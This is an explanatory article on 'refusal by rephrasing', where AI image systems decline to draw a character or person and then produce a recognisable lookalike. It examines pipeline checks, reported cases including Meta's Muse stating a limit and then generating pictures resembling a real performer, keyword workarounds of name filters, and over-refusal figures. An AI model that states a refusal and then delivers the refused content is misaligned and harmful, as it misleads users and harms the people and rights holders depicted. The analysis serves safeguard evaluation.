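# Refusal by rephrasing: when an AI system declines an image and then draws it from substitute parts

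## What does it mean to decline an image and then draw it anyway?

Refusal by rephrasing is a failure in which an AI system that makes pictures declines to depict something and then produces, or offers to produce, the same recognisable content from other words or components. The target is the thing it declined to depict, such as a cartoon character, a real person, an artist's style or a violent scene. The target's identifying features are the combination of visual traits that let viewers recognise it without its name.

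Landymore gives a small example in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Generate Copyrighted Characters on ChatGPT*, an October 2025 article for the news site Futurism. Landymore asked GPT-5, then the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for a cartoon image of Snoopy, the dog from the comic strip *Peanuts*. GPT-5 replied that it "can't create or recreate copyrighted characters", but offered to draw a "beagle-styled cartoon dog inspired by Snoopy's general aesthetic".

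Futurism did not accept the offer, so the case documents only a proposal, and nobody knows whether the beagle would have looked like Snoopy. Landymore instead slightly reworded his own request, and ChatGPT drew an unmistakable Snoopy. That picture is more embarrassing for OpenAI, but the user rather than ChatGPT supplied the new wording.

### The path of a request

A refusal and a picture can turn up in the same conversation because several separate decisions lie between the user's message and the reply. Many products join two models. A chat model talks with the user and decides whether and how to request an image, and an image model turns instructions into a picture. The text that the chat model sends across is the tool prompt, which the user often never sees. A request then runs roughly as follows:

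1. The user asks for a picture.
2. The chat model decides what to do. It can decline, offer something else, or call the image tool.
3. If it calls the tool, it writes the tool prompt.
4. An input check, which is automatic moderation of the request, lets the prompt through or blocks it.
5. The image model draws. Some image models also accept a negative prompt, a list of things to steer away from while drawing.
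6. An output check examines the finished image and lets it through or blocks it.
7. The result goes back to the chat model, which writes the reply.

OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, documents the skeleton of this sequence for its own image tool: the model decides whether the conversation needs an image, writes a prompt, receives the result and works it into its response. The checks appear in OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that the company publishes with its models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request against policy before anything goes to the image model. A separate monitor then examines all text and images going into the generator, and examines the finished picture again before the user sees it. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a successor, Images 2.6.)

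The image model may not receive the user's own words. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", and developers can read the revised text in a separate field. Microsoft tells customers of its Azure cloud service that they cannot switch this revision off for DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image model from 2023. Much of the revision only adds detail. Here, prompt rewriting means changing the request to remove protected or prohibited content, which OpenAI also did. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists removing public figures' names and describing branded objects generically among OpenAI's safeguards.

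The two-model description is a simplification for some systems. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the company built image generation into GPT-4o itself and no longer relied on a separate DALL·E model. The decisions were still distinct, since OpenAI continued to measure the chat model's refusals separately from the blocking of prompts and outputs.

A refusal can come from the chat model, which sees the conversation, from the input check, which sees the text and images headed for the generator, or from the output check, which sees the finished picture. When OpenAI ran DALL·E 3 on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce public figures, the chat model refused 33.8% and the image side refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure. The input and output checks also miss different violations. In the tests behind OpenAI's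 *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an automated grader judged 685 pictures from the standard mode to violate policy. The input check caught 529 of these, including 60 that the output check missed, and the output check caught 598, including 129 that the input check missed.

An AI system can also refuse a request in words and still draw the image. Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* describes asking Microsoft's Copilot assistant in January 2024 for Mickey Mouse smoking a cigarette. Copilot declined, citing its ethical guidelines and Disney's terms of service, but four pictures of Mickey Mouse smoking appeared directly below the refusal. Microsoft has had more than two years to change this behaviour, so the case is weak evidence about Copilot today, but it shows that the written refusal and the picture can come from different decisions.

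### A definition in three conditions

Refusal by rephrasing has occurred when three things are true:

- The system expressed a refusal or returned a block.
- An image followed, or a description ready for the user to submit.
- People who do not know the request recognise the target in the resulting picture.

The last condition matters most. Anyone who has just asked for Snoopy will look for Snoopy in whatever beagle appears, so someone without that expectation has to judge the image. Asking a person or a model what an image shows, without revealing the request, is called blind recognition. It tests only whether the image shows what the system declined to draw. Whether the picture infringes a copyright is for a court to decide.

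By this standard, the Snoopy exchange is only an offer of refusal by rephrasing, since no beagle was drawn. The Copilot exchange comes closer to a completed case because it includes a refusal, pictures and a character so recognizable that a blind test is hardly necessary. But Tom's Hardware did not report the tool prompts, so an outsider cannot tell whether Copilot changed any words.

### Four forms

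A system may say that it cannot draw the target and openly offer a lookalike, as happened at the start of the Snoopy exchange. When Tom's Hardware asked ChatGPT for Toy Story in 2024, the chatbot offered an image "in a style similar to Toy Story" and drew two cowboy toys, one of them in a suit like Buzz Lightyear's. The picture muddled the identifying features, and a viewer who hadn't seen the request might or might not have named the film, but the user at least knew that it was a substitute.

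In a silent substitution, the system changes the request and draws the result without telling the user. This form fits the definition least well because the user may never see a refusal. It still counts because a rule that removes a person's name from the tool prompt amounts to a decision not to depict that person. Such a rule can fail, as it did in the early version of DALL·E 3. In OpenAI's examples, the rewriting replaced the names of politicians and an athlete with general descriptions, but the image model sometimes drew the public figures anyway. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an output check for public figures. In its test with 500 synthetic requests, the share of images containing public figures fell from 2.5% to zero.

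In an automatic retry, the system makes another attempt by itself after a block, and the user sees only the last picture. DALL·E 3 did this for sexually suggestive images. When the output check flagged one, the system resubmitted the prompt with a setting that steered the drawing away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%. This was a good repair because the second picture differed in the respect that had caused the block. A retry becomes refusal by rephrasing when the new attempt keeps the identifying features and changes only enough wording to get past the check. Current products have the parts for such a loop. Images 2.0 can "double-check its output", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), and OpenRouter's tool lets a model generate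 several images within one request, but this is not evidence that any product uses its loop to get around its own block.

In the last form, the chat model declines to draw but gives the user a description that could produce a picture, and the user submits it. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* describes something close to this. After a refusal, the reporter used ChatGPT's suggestions and got a monster that he called "not completely unfamiliar". Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the other forms because a person chose to send the text.

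### Two things that look similar

When a user rewords a blocked request and gets the picture, the safeguard has failed, but the system has not supplied a substitute for what it declined. Most of Landymore's findings are of this kind. He got images of Garfield, Betty Boop, SpongeBob and several others after small changes of wording, and sometimes with no change. In 2023, OpenAI's testers encountered a related weakness they called visual synonyms, which are harmless words that produce content a filter was meant to stop.

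The two cases are easy to confuse because both can rely on indirect anchoring, which means getting a particular character from general words associated with it, without its name. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) treats this as a property of image models, and its tests showed that current models could still generate characters whose names did not appear in the prompt. A description works the same way whoever wrote it, so classifying a case requires knowing who wrote the description, and screenshots of a conversation often leave that out.

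A real alternative is harder to distinguish from refusal by rephrasing, because the reply can read exactly the same. Tom's Hardware also asked ChatGPT for the hero of the film *Highlander* as played by Christopher Lambert. The chatbot promised a highlander in a similar style who would not resemble the actor, and the reporter wrote that the picture "looked nothing like the movie". The wording is very close to the Snoopy offer, so the two cases can be distinguished only by their pictures. Deciding how different a picture must be requires a separate standard.

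OpenAI now trains for this kind of substitution. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, is trained to turn a violating request into a safe one. On prompts written to provoke violations, before any blocking, 6.7% of its images broke policy, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. That is decent evidence that a model can learn to change what a picture shows and not just how the prompt describes it. The result may not carry over to cartoon characters. OpenAI's examples of the tested categories are violence and sexual content, and the later card for Images 2.5, which breaks its results down by category, has no line for copyrighted characters.

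Companies have a good reason not to have the chat model simply refuse and stop. Doing so can lead to over-refusal, which means declining or blocking requests that the policy permits. OpenAI (2025) measured this for GPT-4o on conversations collected from outside testers who had tried to break the safeguards. With only the prompt and output blocks in place, the system avoided violating output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the safety figure to 97.1%, but it also raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written in the week of that launch, the head of model behaviour at OpenAI described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. Someone who wants a comic-strip dog should be able to get one, but it becomes a problem if that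 dog is Snoopy.

### Why it counts as a failure

An AI system usually refuses an image because of what the picture would show. When a MediaPost reporter asked ChatGPT for a violent scene with Disney's Snow White, the chatbot declined, saying that "creating new imagery of her" in such a setting would be unauthorised derivative content. A chat model's account of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are, but this one fits the way OpenAI built the system. It includes a check on the finished picture, which makes sense only if the picture itself can be the problem. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* similarly describes characters as behaving like general concepts, which can appear in many poses, sizes and variations. Taking the name out of the tool prompt removes one word that leads to the character, but the remaining words may still produce it.

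The same reasoning holds for real people, where the objection is to the likeness, and for harmful scenes, where the objection is to what the viewer sees. Artistic style is less clear. OpenAI made DALL·E 3 refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist and kept a blocklist of artists' names, so the rule depended largely on the name. When a request names no artist, viewers may also disagree about whether the picture is in somebody's style, far more than they would about whether a picture shows Mickey Mouse.

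Refusal by rephrasing also misinforms the user. A person who reads that the system cannot draw a protected character, and then receives an "original" one, has some reason to think the new picture is safe to use, though it may not be. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Tom's Hardware that an infringing image is still infringing if the prompt was neutral, and that the user could be liable for damages. The user may print the picture on a T-shirt without realizing that it shows the protected character, which someone who asked for the character by name and got it would know.

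## How often has it been seen in systems people use?

Nobody knows how common refusal by rephrasing is. Journalists have published one case that comes close to meeting all three conditions, in which Meta's AI assistant Muse recreated a real woman under another name. In a second case, ChatGPT refused to draw a picture-book monster and then drew a loose likeness of it. The other evidence, including a commercial audit of 15 models, covers only part of the pattern.

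### The Gruffalo test

The Gruffalo is the monster in a 1999 children's book. The book's illustrator, Axel Scheffler, said he was "seriously considering" legal action after seeing AI-generated pictures of his character in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. In November 2026 a TechRadar reporter tested whether ChatGPT and Google's Gemini would draw the Gruffalo.

ChatGPT refused a reporter's simple request for a picture of the Gruffalo. The reporter then wrote a longer prompt, "using ChatGPT's inspiration", which asked for an "original" woodland monster and left out the name. The prompt listed ten features of the creature's body and posture and specified a picture-book style. ChatGPT drew it, and the reporter called the result "not quite the Gruffalo, but also not completely unfamiliar". It was slimmer and friendlier-looking than the real Gruffalo, though we can't infer much from the friendliness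 because the prompt had asked for it.

The system refused and then produced an image, but it's doubtful whether the image showed the Gruffalo. The only person who judged it had just been trying to get a Gruffalo, and even he didn't quite call it one. Someone who hadn't seen the prompt might have recognized the character at once or seen only a generic monster.

It is also unclear how much of the description came from ChatGPT, because the article prints the final prompt without showing who contributed which parts. If ChatGPT listed the distinctive features, it supplied a way to draw a character it had just declined to draw. But the reporter may have added those features himself after ChatGPT proposed only an original monster, which would make this an ordinary user workaround.

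The reporter gave Gemini 3.8 "the exact same starting prompt as before" and got a much better likeness, a Gruffalo nearly indistinguishable from the original, together with the Mouse from the same book. It is unclear from the article whether this prompt was the simple request that ChatGPT had refused or the long description. If it was the simple request, Gemini just drew a character it was asked for. If it was the description, Gemini drew the Gruffalo without being given its name and added a character the prompt never mentioned, which would be a striking example of indirect anchoring. The word "starting" and the presence of the Mouse make the simple request more likely.

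Either way, Gemini had not refused, so its first picture is not a case of refusal by rephrasing. Its next two pictures are easier to interpret because the reporter named the character in both prompts. Gemini drew the book lying on a wooden table, then an Oktoberfest poster with the Gruffalo in lederhosen, even though the second prompt described the character as copyright protected. Three successes in three attempts are decent evidence that Gemini had no reliable block on the Gruffalo that month. ChatGPT's single picture is much weaker evidence about what usually follows a refusal.

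### An audit of 15 models

In October 2026 VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for copyright violations, presented its first quarterly report. The Russian film site Фильм Про summarised the results in *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. VN.ai tested 15 popular models, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, and each produced a protected character at least once when the user had not directly named it. The image generator Midjourney v8.1 ranked worst.

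The audit is the broadest evidence that current products can draw characters the prompt doesn't name. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* found the same weakness in 2024 models, and the audit suggests that two more years of development did not remove it.

But a reader can infer very little about frequency from "at least once." If a model draws an unnamed protected character on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that auditors see it at least once in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a better than 99% chance of failing at least once in 500 attempts, while one that fails half the time passes 99% after only seven. Фильм Про does not give the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell these two models apart.

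VN.ai also measured what it calls brand safety, which concerns well-known characters appearing in unsuitable scenes, such as violent ones. Midjourney produced such violations on 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax H3, a Chinese model, did so in 55% of cases when it made video from a supplied image. Neither figure measures how often systems draw unnamed characters or how often refusal by rephrasing occurs. The MiniMax figure also involves a different task than drawing a character from words alone.

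Фильм Про does not report whether any model refused before producing a character, who judged whether the pictures were recognisable, or how VN.ai chose its prompts. The audit is therefore evidence only for the last part of the pattern, a recognisable image without the name.

VN.ai also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells this kind of checking and alarming findings are good for demand. The findings may still be accurate, but that interest is a good reason to see the prompts and pictures before relying on them. Its founder, Nelson Chu, says the violations happen because they are useful to developers, who in his view gain paying customers from popular characters. He may well be right, but an image test can't establish a company's motives.

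### A real person under another name

The most complete case comes from outside copyright. Cole's *No One Is Like This* (2026), written for the technology site 404 Media, describes tests of Muse by the adult performer Vanniall. She had heard that fans were using chatbots to practise conversations with her, and she wanted to know how Muse would treat a fan who pushed her boundaries. Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) describes the exchange in detail.

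Vanniall posed as a fan and asked Muse to rehearse a meeting with her at a convention. Muse agreed to play her. When the "fan" asked for a version of her who would never say no, Muse refused to turn a real person into someone who consents to anything sexual. Vanniall then proposed a character called Vee who was "inspired" by her. Muse said it could invent a fictional character with general traits, but could not rename Vanniall and keep her identity. It then generated pictures that closely resembled her anyway, while the conversation became sexual. The pictures were suggestive, but Muse did not produce nudes.

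IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* describes the refusal a little differently, as a requirement that Vee have a genuinely different identity and appearance. In both accounts, Muse stated a limit and then crossed it.

The exchange clearly meets the first two conditions for refusal by rephrasing, since Muse declined to keep Vanniall's identity under a new name and then produced pictures. The evidence for the third is good but incomplete. Vanniall recognised herself and Cole's report described a close resemblance, but both knew whom Muse was supposed to be avoiding. No one seems to have shown the pictures to someone who didn't know. Still, the pictures included a necklace with a black pendant that Vanniall had worn for years, which Muse took from public photographs. A new character with only general traits would be very unlikely to have the same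 necklace by chance.

When Vanniall challenged Muse, it agreed that the face, hair, clothes, necklace and setting together amounted to her. This describes well how identifying features work, but it's weak evidence about the pictures because chatbots often agree with a user who accuses them of something.

This case differs from the copyright ones in two ways. First, the user proposed the renamed character, so Muse did not come up with the substitute itself, although it did choose what Vee looked like. Second, the likeness may have come from photographs rather than words. According to IBTimes UK, Muse said it had found photographs on Vanniall's website and from professional shoots. If it used them to make the pictures, deleting her name from the tool prompt would not have prevented the resemblance.

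Cole repeated the experiment on herself, using a new account that held almost no information about her. Muse moved quickly into explicit conversation and did not mention a distinction between a real person and an "inspired" character. It made an image of her from a photograph on her publisher's website. When asked for a more explicit image, Muse refused, and neither Infobae nor IBTimes UK describes a substitute. In this test, Muse produced an unauthorised likeness without first refusing, and its later refusal apparently held.

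Using someone's likeness without permission is also a serious failure, but it differs from refusal by rephrasing. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* found in 2025 that chatbots using celebrities' names and likenesses had created intimate images of them without their permission. In Vanniall's case, by contrast, Muse recognised the problem and explained it to the user, then produced the pictures anyway.

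In an older example, from February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from depicting humans after a scandal over its historical pictures. Al-Sibai, in *Google Blocked Gemini From Generating Images of Humans*, found that it would still draw clowns if the request placed them in particular settings, though it declined to draw a clown alone. The reporter rather than Gemini had changed the subject, so this was a user working around a rule. It mainly shows how hard it is to forbid a category as broad as "people" when so many other words imply a person.

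The Muse result is weak evidence about violent scenes, which would need their own tests. A likeness has to match a particular face, but a system could redraw a refused violent scene in many ways, some of them acceptable.

### Refusing in words and complying in pictures

The closest thing to a systematic measurement is a study of stereotypes accepted for EMNLP 2026, a language technology conference. Digital Trends describes it in *AI can’t tell if you’re gay or straight*. The researchers tested two image models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on 1,002 AI-generated faces. When shown pairs of faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused in 92% of cases and GPT in 91%. The researchers then asked the models to edit faces to make the people look gay or straight. GPT complied more than 70% of the time and Gemini more than 99%.

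The researchers also checked whether the edits were recognisable. Although the models had declined to say what a gay person looks like, their edits were consistent enough for another AI system to identify the intended sexual-orientation category with 83% to 88% accuracy across 14,131 modified images. Guessing between gay and straight would be right about half the time.

That is good evidence that a model's refusals in text don't reliably extend to its images. The study doesn't measure how often refusal by rephrasing happens, because the question and the edit were separate requests, and a model that declined to judge a face hadn't declined to edit one. It also used synthetic faces, so the figures might differ for photographs of real people.

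No published study appears to measure how often a refusal is followed by a recognisable picture of the refused target, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* measured recognisable characters but did not start from refusals. OpenAI's system cards come closer. They report refusals, blocks and the violations that got past every safeguard, but they do not separately count violations that followed a refusal.

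### Why these reports don't add up to a rate

None of these sources gives the total number of refusals, so we can't calculate from them how often a refusal is followed by a recognisable substitute. Most describe a single conversation. If that conversation has one refusal and one recognisable substitute, the observed rate is 100%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Combining the cases wouldn't help much, because the reporters used different products, tried different targets and had different ideas of what counts as recognisable.

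The targets are not a random sample either. TechRadar chose the Gruffalo because its illustrator was already complaining about AI pictures of it, and Landymore's Snoopy is one of the world's most famous cartoon dogs. Famous targets are probably recognized more often than obscure ones would be, but they may also attract more protection. When Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reported that Gemini had begun to block Disney characters, Gemini would still draw Shrek, who belongs to other companies.

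The tool prompts are also missing. TechRadar printed what its reporter typed but not what ChatGPT sent to the image model, and the accounts of the Muse case don't include the instructions behind Vee's pictures. Without the prompts, an outsider can see that a lookalike appeared but not what caused it. The chat model may have described the target, passed along a photograph, or sent something harmless that the image model turned into a likeness, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

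Products also change faster than anyone publishes about them. Android Authority had obtained Disney characters from Gemini on two days in December 2025, before the block. In Al-Sibai's test two years earlier, Gemini began to refuse some requests for clowns within a single session and eventually stopped making any images. VN.ai found that Seedance improved noticeably after Hollywood studios sent formal demands to stop. An average across several months would mix systems that behave quite differently under the same name.

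It is unclear whether the published cases make the problem look more or less common than it is. Journalists have little reason to write about a refusal that stayed a refusal, or about a substitute that looked nothing like what the system had declined to draw, so the cases they publish are the bad ones. But silent substitutions can go unnoticed and therefore unreported, and somebody who asked for an original monster and got a famous one may not recognise it.

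## Why does an image model draw a character nobody named?

An image model can draw a famous character from general words because similar words accompanied pictures of that character in its training data. The best-known example in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* is the prompt "videogame, plumber", which consistently produced Mario, Nintendo's mascot. Neither word refers to a moustache, a red cap or blue overalls, so the model supplied those details, which is the simplest form of indirect anchoring.

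### From captions to characters

Developers train image models on huge numbers of captioned pictures. For a diffusion model, a common type, they add random noise to the pictures, and the model learns to remove it using the captions as a guide. To draw something new, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt as a guide.

The model usually doesn't keep the individual pictures. *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (Sag, 2023) explains this with coffee cups. If the training data contained only one coffee cup, the model would in effect store a compressed copy of that picture. With thousands of different cups, it stores something more abstract, roughly what the cups have in common. What a thousand pictures of Snoopy have in common is the character himself.

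A few general words can together lead to one character. Suppose that 1,000 training pictures have "plumber" in their captions and 40 of them, or 4%, show Mario. If 50 of the 1,000 captions also contain "videogame", and all 40 Mario pictures are among them, Mario's share of those 50 is 80%. If the prompt adds a red cap, which all 40 Marios wear but only one of the other ten plumbers does, his share rises to 40 out of 41, or about 98%.

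These are invented numbers, but the rule behind them is general. Each new trait multiplies the odds in favour of the character by

P(trait | character) / P(trait | everyone else who fits the prompt so far).

A trait the character always has and others rarely have greatly multiplies the odds that a picture shows that character. A trait everybody shares doesn't change the odds, and one the character never has, such as a business suit for Mario, should lower them. No single trait has to be unusual. Many people wear red caps and many have moustaches, but very few pictures show a videogame plumber with both who isn't Mario.

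Many diffusion models also amplify the prompt's influence through a setting called the guidance scale. In the idealised formula, a guidance scale of *w* raises the fit between words and picture to the power *w*. If a prompt fits Mario twice as well as it fits some other plumber, a scale of 1 favours Mario by a factor of 2, a scale of 3 by a factor of 8, and a scale of 7.5 by a factor of about 181. Real models follow this formula only loosely, but it helps explain why a mild association in the captions can lead a model to draw the famous character almost every time, even though the prompt leaves room for others.

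### The CopyCat experiments

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* introduced CopyCat, a test suite for measuring this, with 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy. The paper tested four image models that anyone can download and run (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF), a video model called VideoFusion and, less systematically, DALL·E 3. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but no later study has examined the choice of words as closely.

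CopyCat has two measures. DETECT is the number of characters recognised in the output:

DETECT = Σ *d*(C, image of C),

where *d* is 1 if the detector finds character C in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. With one picture for each of the 50 characters, DETECT runs from 0 to 50. The detector was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. On a sample of 200 pictures, it agreed with the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time. That is good enough to trust large differences in DETECT, though not a difference of one or two characters.

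CONS measures whether the picture still gives the user roughly what they wanted. For each character, the researchers wrote a general description, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. A second model estimated the probability that the picture matched that description, and CONS is the average of these probabilities over all 50 characters. Mickey and a different cartoon mouse would both score well on CONS, but only Mickey would add one to DETECT. The researchers needed both measures because a blank picture would do perfectly on DETECT but badly on CONS. In their tests, about 0.75 was a high CONS score and about 0.33 a low one.

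The results below are for Playground v2.5, the model that the researchers studied most closely. Those with decimals are averages over repeated runs.

| Prompt | Characters recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 |
| 5 keywords chosen from LAION captions | 19.7 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 |
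| Name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| Name with three letters replaced | 1 |

Fifty keywords without the name worked practically as well as the name. This may be partly because the researchers asked GPT-4 for words that described the character's appearance or were "very related" to the character, so a list could include more than visual traits. The 60-word descriptions had to describe how the character looks, so they are closer to what a chat model might write after a refusal. They still produced 21 characters in these runs. Elsewhere the paper reports 24, or 48%, for the descriptions ranked most similar to the character's name, and its appendix gives 26 for what seems to be the same test. The lowest-ranked descriptions produced 16.

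Those rankings came from the search for effective words. The researchers started with a pool of 50 candidate keywords per character and compared three ways of picking the best:

- **Language model.** GPT-4 simply listed the top keywords for the character.
- **Embedding similarity.** The image model's text encoder turns words into vectors, which are lists of numbers. If **c** is the vector for the character's name and **w** the vector for a keyword, their similarity is **c**·**w** / (‖**c**‖‖**w**‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.
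- **Co-occurrence.** The researchers counted how many documents contained both the name and the keyword. They did this for LAION, a collection of image captions often used to train image models, and for three collections of ordinary text.

Choosing keywords by counting in LAION's captions worked best for most list lengths. Five keywords chosen this way nearly matched a 60-word description, and 20 chosen either this way or by embedding similarity beat it. Five LAION keywords did better than ten curated ones, so the choice of words can matter more than their number.

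LAION's captions predicted the trigger words better than ordinary web text did, and the researchers think this is because image models train on captions. The result is decent evidence for that explanation, because web text should have predicted the words about as well if the models had picked up these associations from culture in general.

A safeguard that removes names may not stop a model from drawing the characters. Replacing one letter of the name cut the number of characters produced from about 30 to eight, while a description that omitted the name produced 21. A description is less sensitive to small changes than a name, because the remaining traits can still identify the character after one of them changes.

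DALL·E 3, a commercial product, showed the same weakness. It returned a content-policy message when the researchers asked for Mario or Batman by name, but drew both when they used descriptive keywords instead. They published examples but no rate, so we don't know how often the block on names failed. Rewriting the prompt was only a partial fix, leaving about 14 of the 30 characters recognisable in a simulation on Playground.

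The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* describes a user who asked ChatGPT for videogame concept art of a plumber exploring pipes full of treasure. The first picture had little of Mario in it apart from a red cap. The user then asked for the character to look into the camera, and got what the article calls a perfect copy of Mario. The second request added no identifying feature. A plausible explanation is that a face seen from the front needs details that the first picture could leave out, and the image model filled them in with Mario's. But the article doesn't show the tool prompt, and ChatGPT may also have added details there.

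The same article suggests that the default comes from the image model and that the software around it can hide the problem. In examples from the researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, Microsoft Designer, which also used DALL·E 3, produced SpongeBob SquarePants from "animated sponge" and Mario from "video game Italian". The same prompts in ChatGPT gave harmless pictures. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which Marcus and Southen published in early 2024, also includes recognisable film, television and game characters from Midjourney.

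### The Snoopy problem

Image models rarely reproduce a particular training picture, but characters often appear in their output. Sag cites an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 new pictures from each one's caption. They found only 109 near-copies.

Sag calls this the Snoopy problem: the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a generative model is to copy it. In a few experiments of his own, Stable Diffusion didn't reproduce a stock photograph of orange macarons when given its caption. Neither Stable Diffusion nor Midjourney could recreate a 1936 Salvador Dalí painting, though the results obviously imitated Dalí. Both models easily drew Snoopy and Mickey Mouse when given the characters' names. None of the Snoopy images matched any picture Sag could find, but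 all were clearly Snoopy.

Snoopy appears in many training pictures, in different poses and settings, and the model learns the features that stay the same. A particular photograph of macarons appears only once or a few times among many other macaron photographs, so the model doesn't learn its particular arrangement. The law can protect a character across all its poses, so a model that has learned only Snoopy's constant features has learned what the law protects.

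The problem can also occur with other images. Sag asked Midjourney for a stencilled girl reaching for a heart-shaped red balloon, a famous image by the street artist Banksy, with and without Banksy's name in the prompt. Both sets of pictures were strikingly similar to the original. Like a character, the image is simple and exists in many slightly different versions with much the same caption.

These demonstrations used a handful of pictures, and the Snoopy and Mickey prompts included the characters' names. They don't show how often a model draws a character the prompt didn't name, but they explain why searching the training data for a matching picture is a poor test of whether a model has copied one.

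Licensing every training picture might not solve the problem. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, still draws recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. A photographer can license a photograph of somebody in a Spider-Man costume without owning the rights to the character. The Spider-Man prompts named the character and the guidance scales were high, between 10 and 20, so this is evidence about how characters get into a model, not about indirect anchoring.

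### Do newer models still do it?

Image models do draw characters that the prompt doesn't name, as the VN.ai audit indicated. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of CopyCat. In March 2026 the team, most of them at Sony AI, tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Every model produced some recognisable content, which appeared about 50% of the time when the prompt included the name and 27–28% of the time when it didn't.

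This result doesn't show a decline from CopyCat's 48%, because CopyCat used only popular characters, whereas Hoag and colleagues deliberately included less famous ones, and many of their models blocked some of the prompts. Results also varied widely by type of target. With 60-word descriptions, the average was 48% for superheroes and villains, 31% for logos, 28% for videogame characters, 27% for other cartoon and comic characters, and 8% for celebrities.

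The low rate for celebrities fits the odds calculation, because a costume combines unusual traits, whereas short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw describe the actor Daniel Craig and many other men. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that their celebrity descriptions were rather generic, and add that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. A low rate from written descriptions is also weak evidence about a system that can work from photographs, as Muse may have done with Vanniall.

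More famous targets appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, though the models refused them only 1.2 times as often. This is consistent with the models defaulting to famous figures. But the detector, an AI model called Qwen3-VL, probably recognises famous characters more easily, so the true gap may be smaller.

The detector is the weakest part of the study. It was right on only 68% of a separate set of labelled images, and the published scores imply that it raised a false alarm on nearly half of the images without the target. Some of those images may have shown other protected characters, which the detector was supposed to flag. The false-alarm rate must also have been much lower for the celebrity prompts, or the 8% result would have been impossible. Still, the detector looked for any recognisable character, person or logo rather than the intended one specifically. The 27–28% figure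 is best treated as a rough estimate.

The prompts could have made that estimate too low or too high. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, wrote them and got some descriptions wrong, giving Wonder Woman golden hair and putting the bite on the left side of the Apple logo. A current chat model would describe both more accurately and might get more recognisable pictures. But some prompts contained words like "iconic", which suggest a famous character. An innocent user who wanted an original heroine would be less likely to use such words.

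Newer examples from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Time Extension's *This Is from Zelda, If You Didn't Know* (2026) describes a game demo that contained the Triforce, a symbol from Nintendo's *Zelda* games. The demo's maker said that its assets were entirely AI-generated. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether someone asked for the symbol or the model added it unprompted.

### Does better prompt-following help?

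Newer image models generally follow long instructions more closely than those of 2023. Whether this makes them more or less likely to draw a character the prompt doesn't name should depend on what else the prompt contains.

Better prompt-following should help a model avoid drawing Mario when the prompt asks for a videogame plumber who is a tall woman in a yellow raincoat. An older model might ignore half of this and draw Mario's cap and moustache anyway, while a newer one should draw the woman. But if the prompt lists a red cap, a moustache, blue overalls and white gloves, better prompt-following should make Mario more likely, because an accurate drawing of that list is a drawing of Mario. A two-word prompt contains hardly any instructions, so the result depends mostly on the model's default.

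No study appears to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence is a comparison of older and newer models from the same company. These are the shares of keyword prompts, all without the name, that produced recognisable content in the tests by Hoag and colleagues:

| Target | DALL·E 3 | GPT Image 1 | Imagen 3 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 40% | 25% | 57% | 56% |
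| Cartoon and comic characters | 23% | 33% | 32% | 41% |
| Videogame characters | 20% | 41% | 36% | 51% |
| Logos | 15% | 53% | 29% | 40% |
| Celebrities | 2% | 16% | 9% | 11% |

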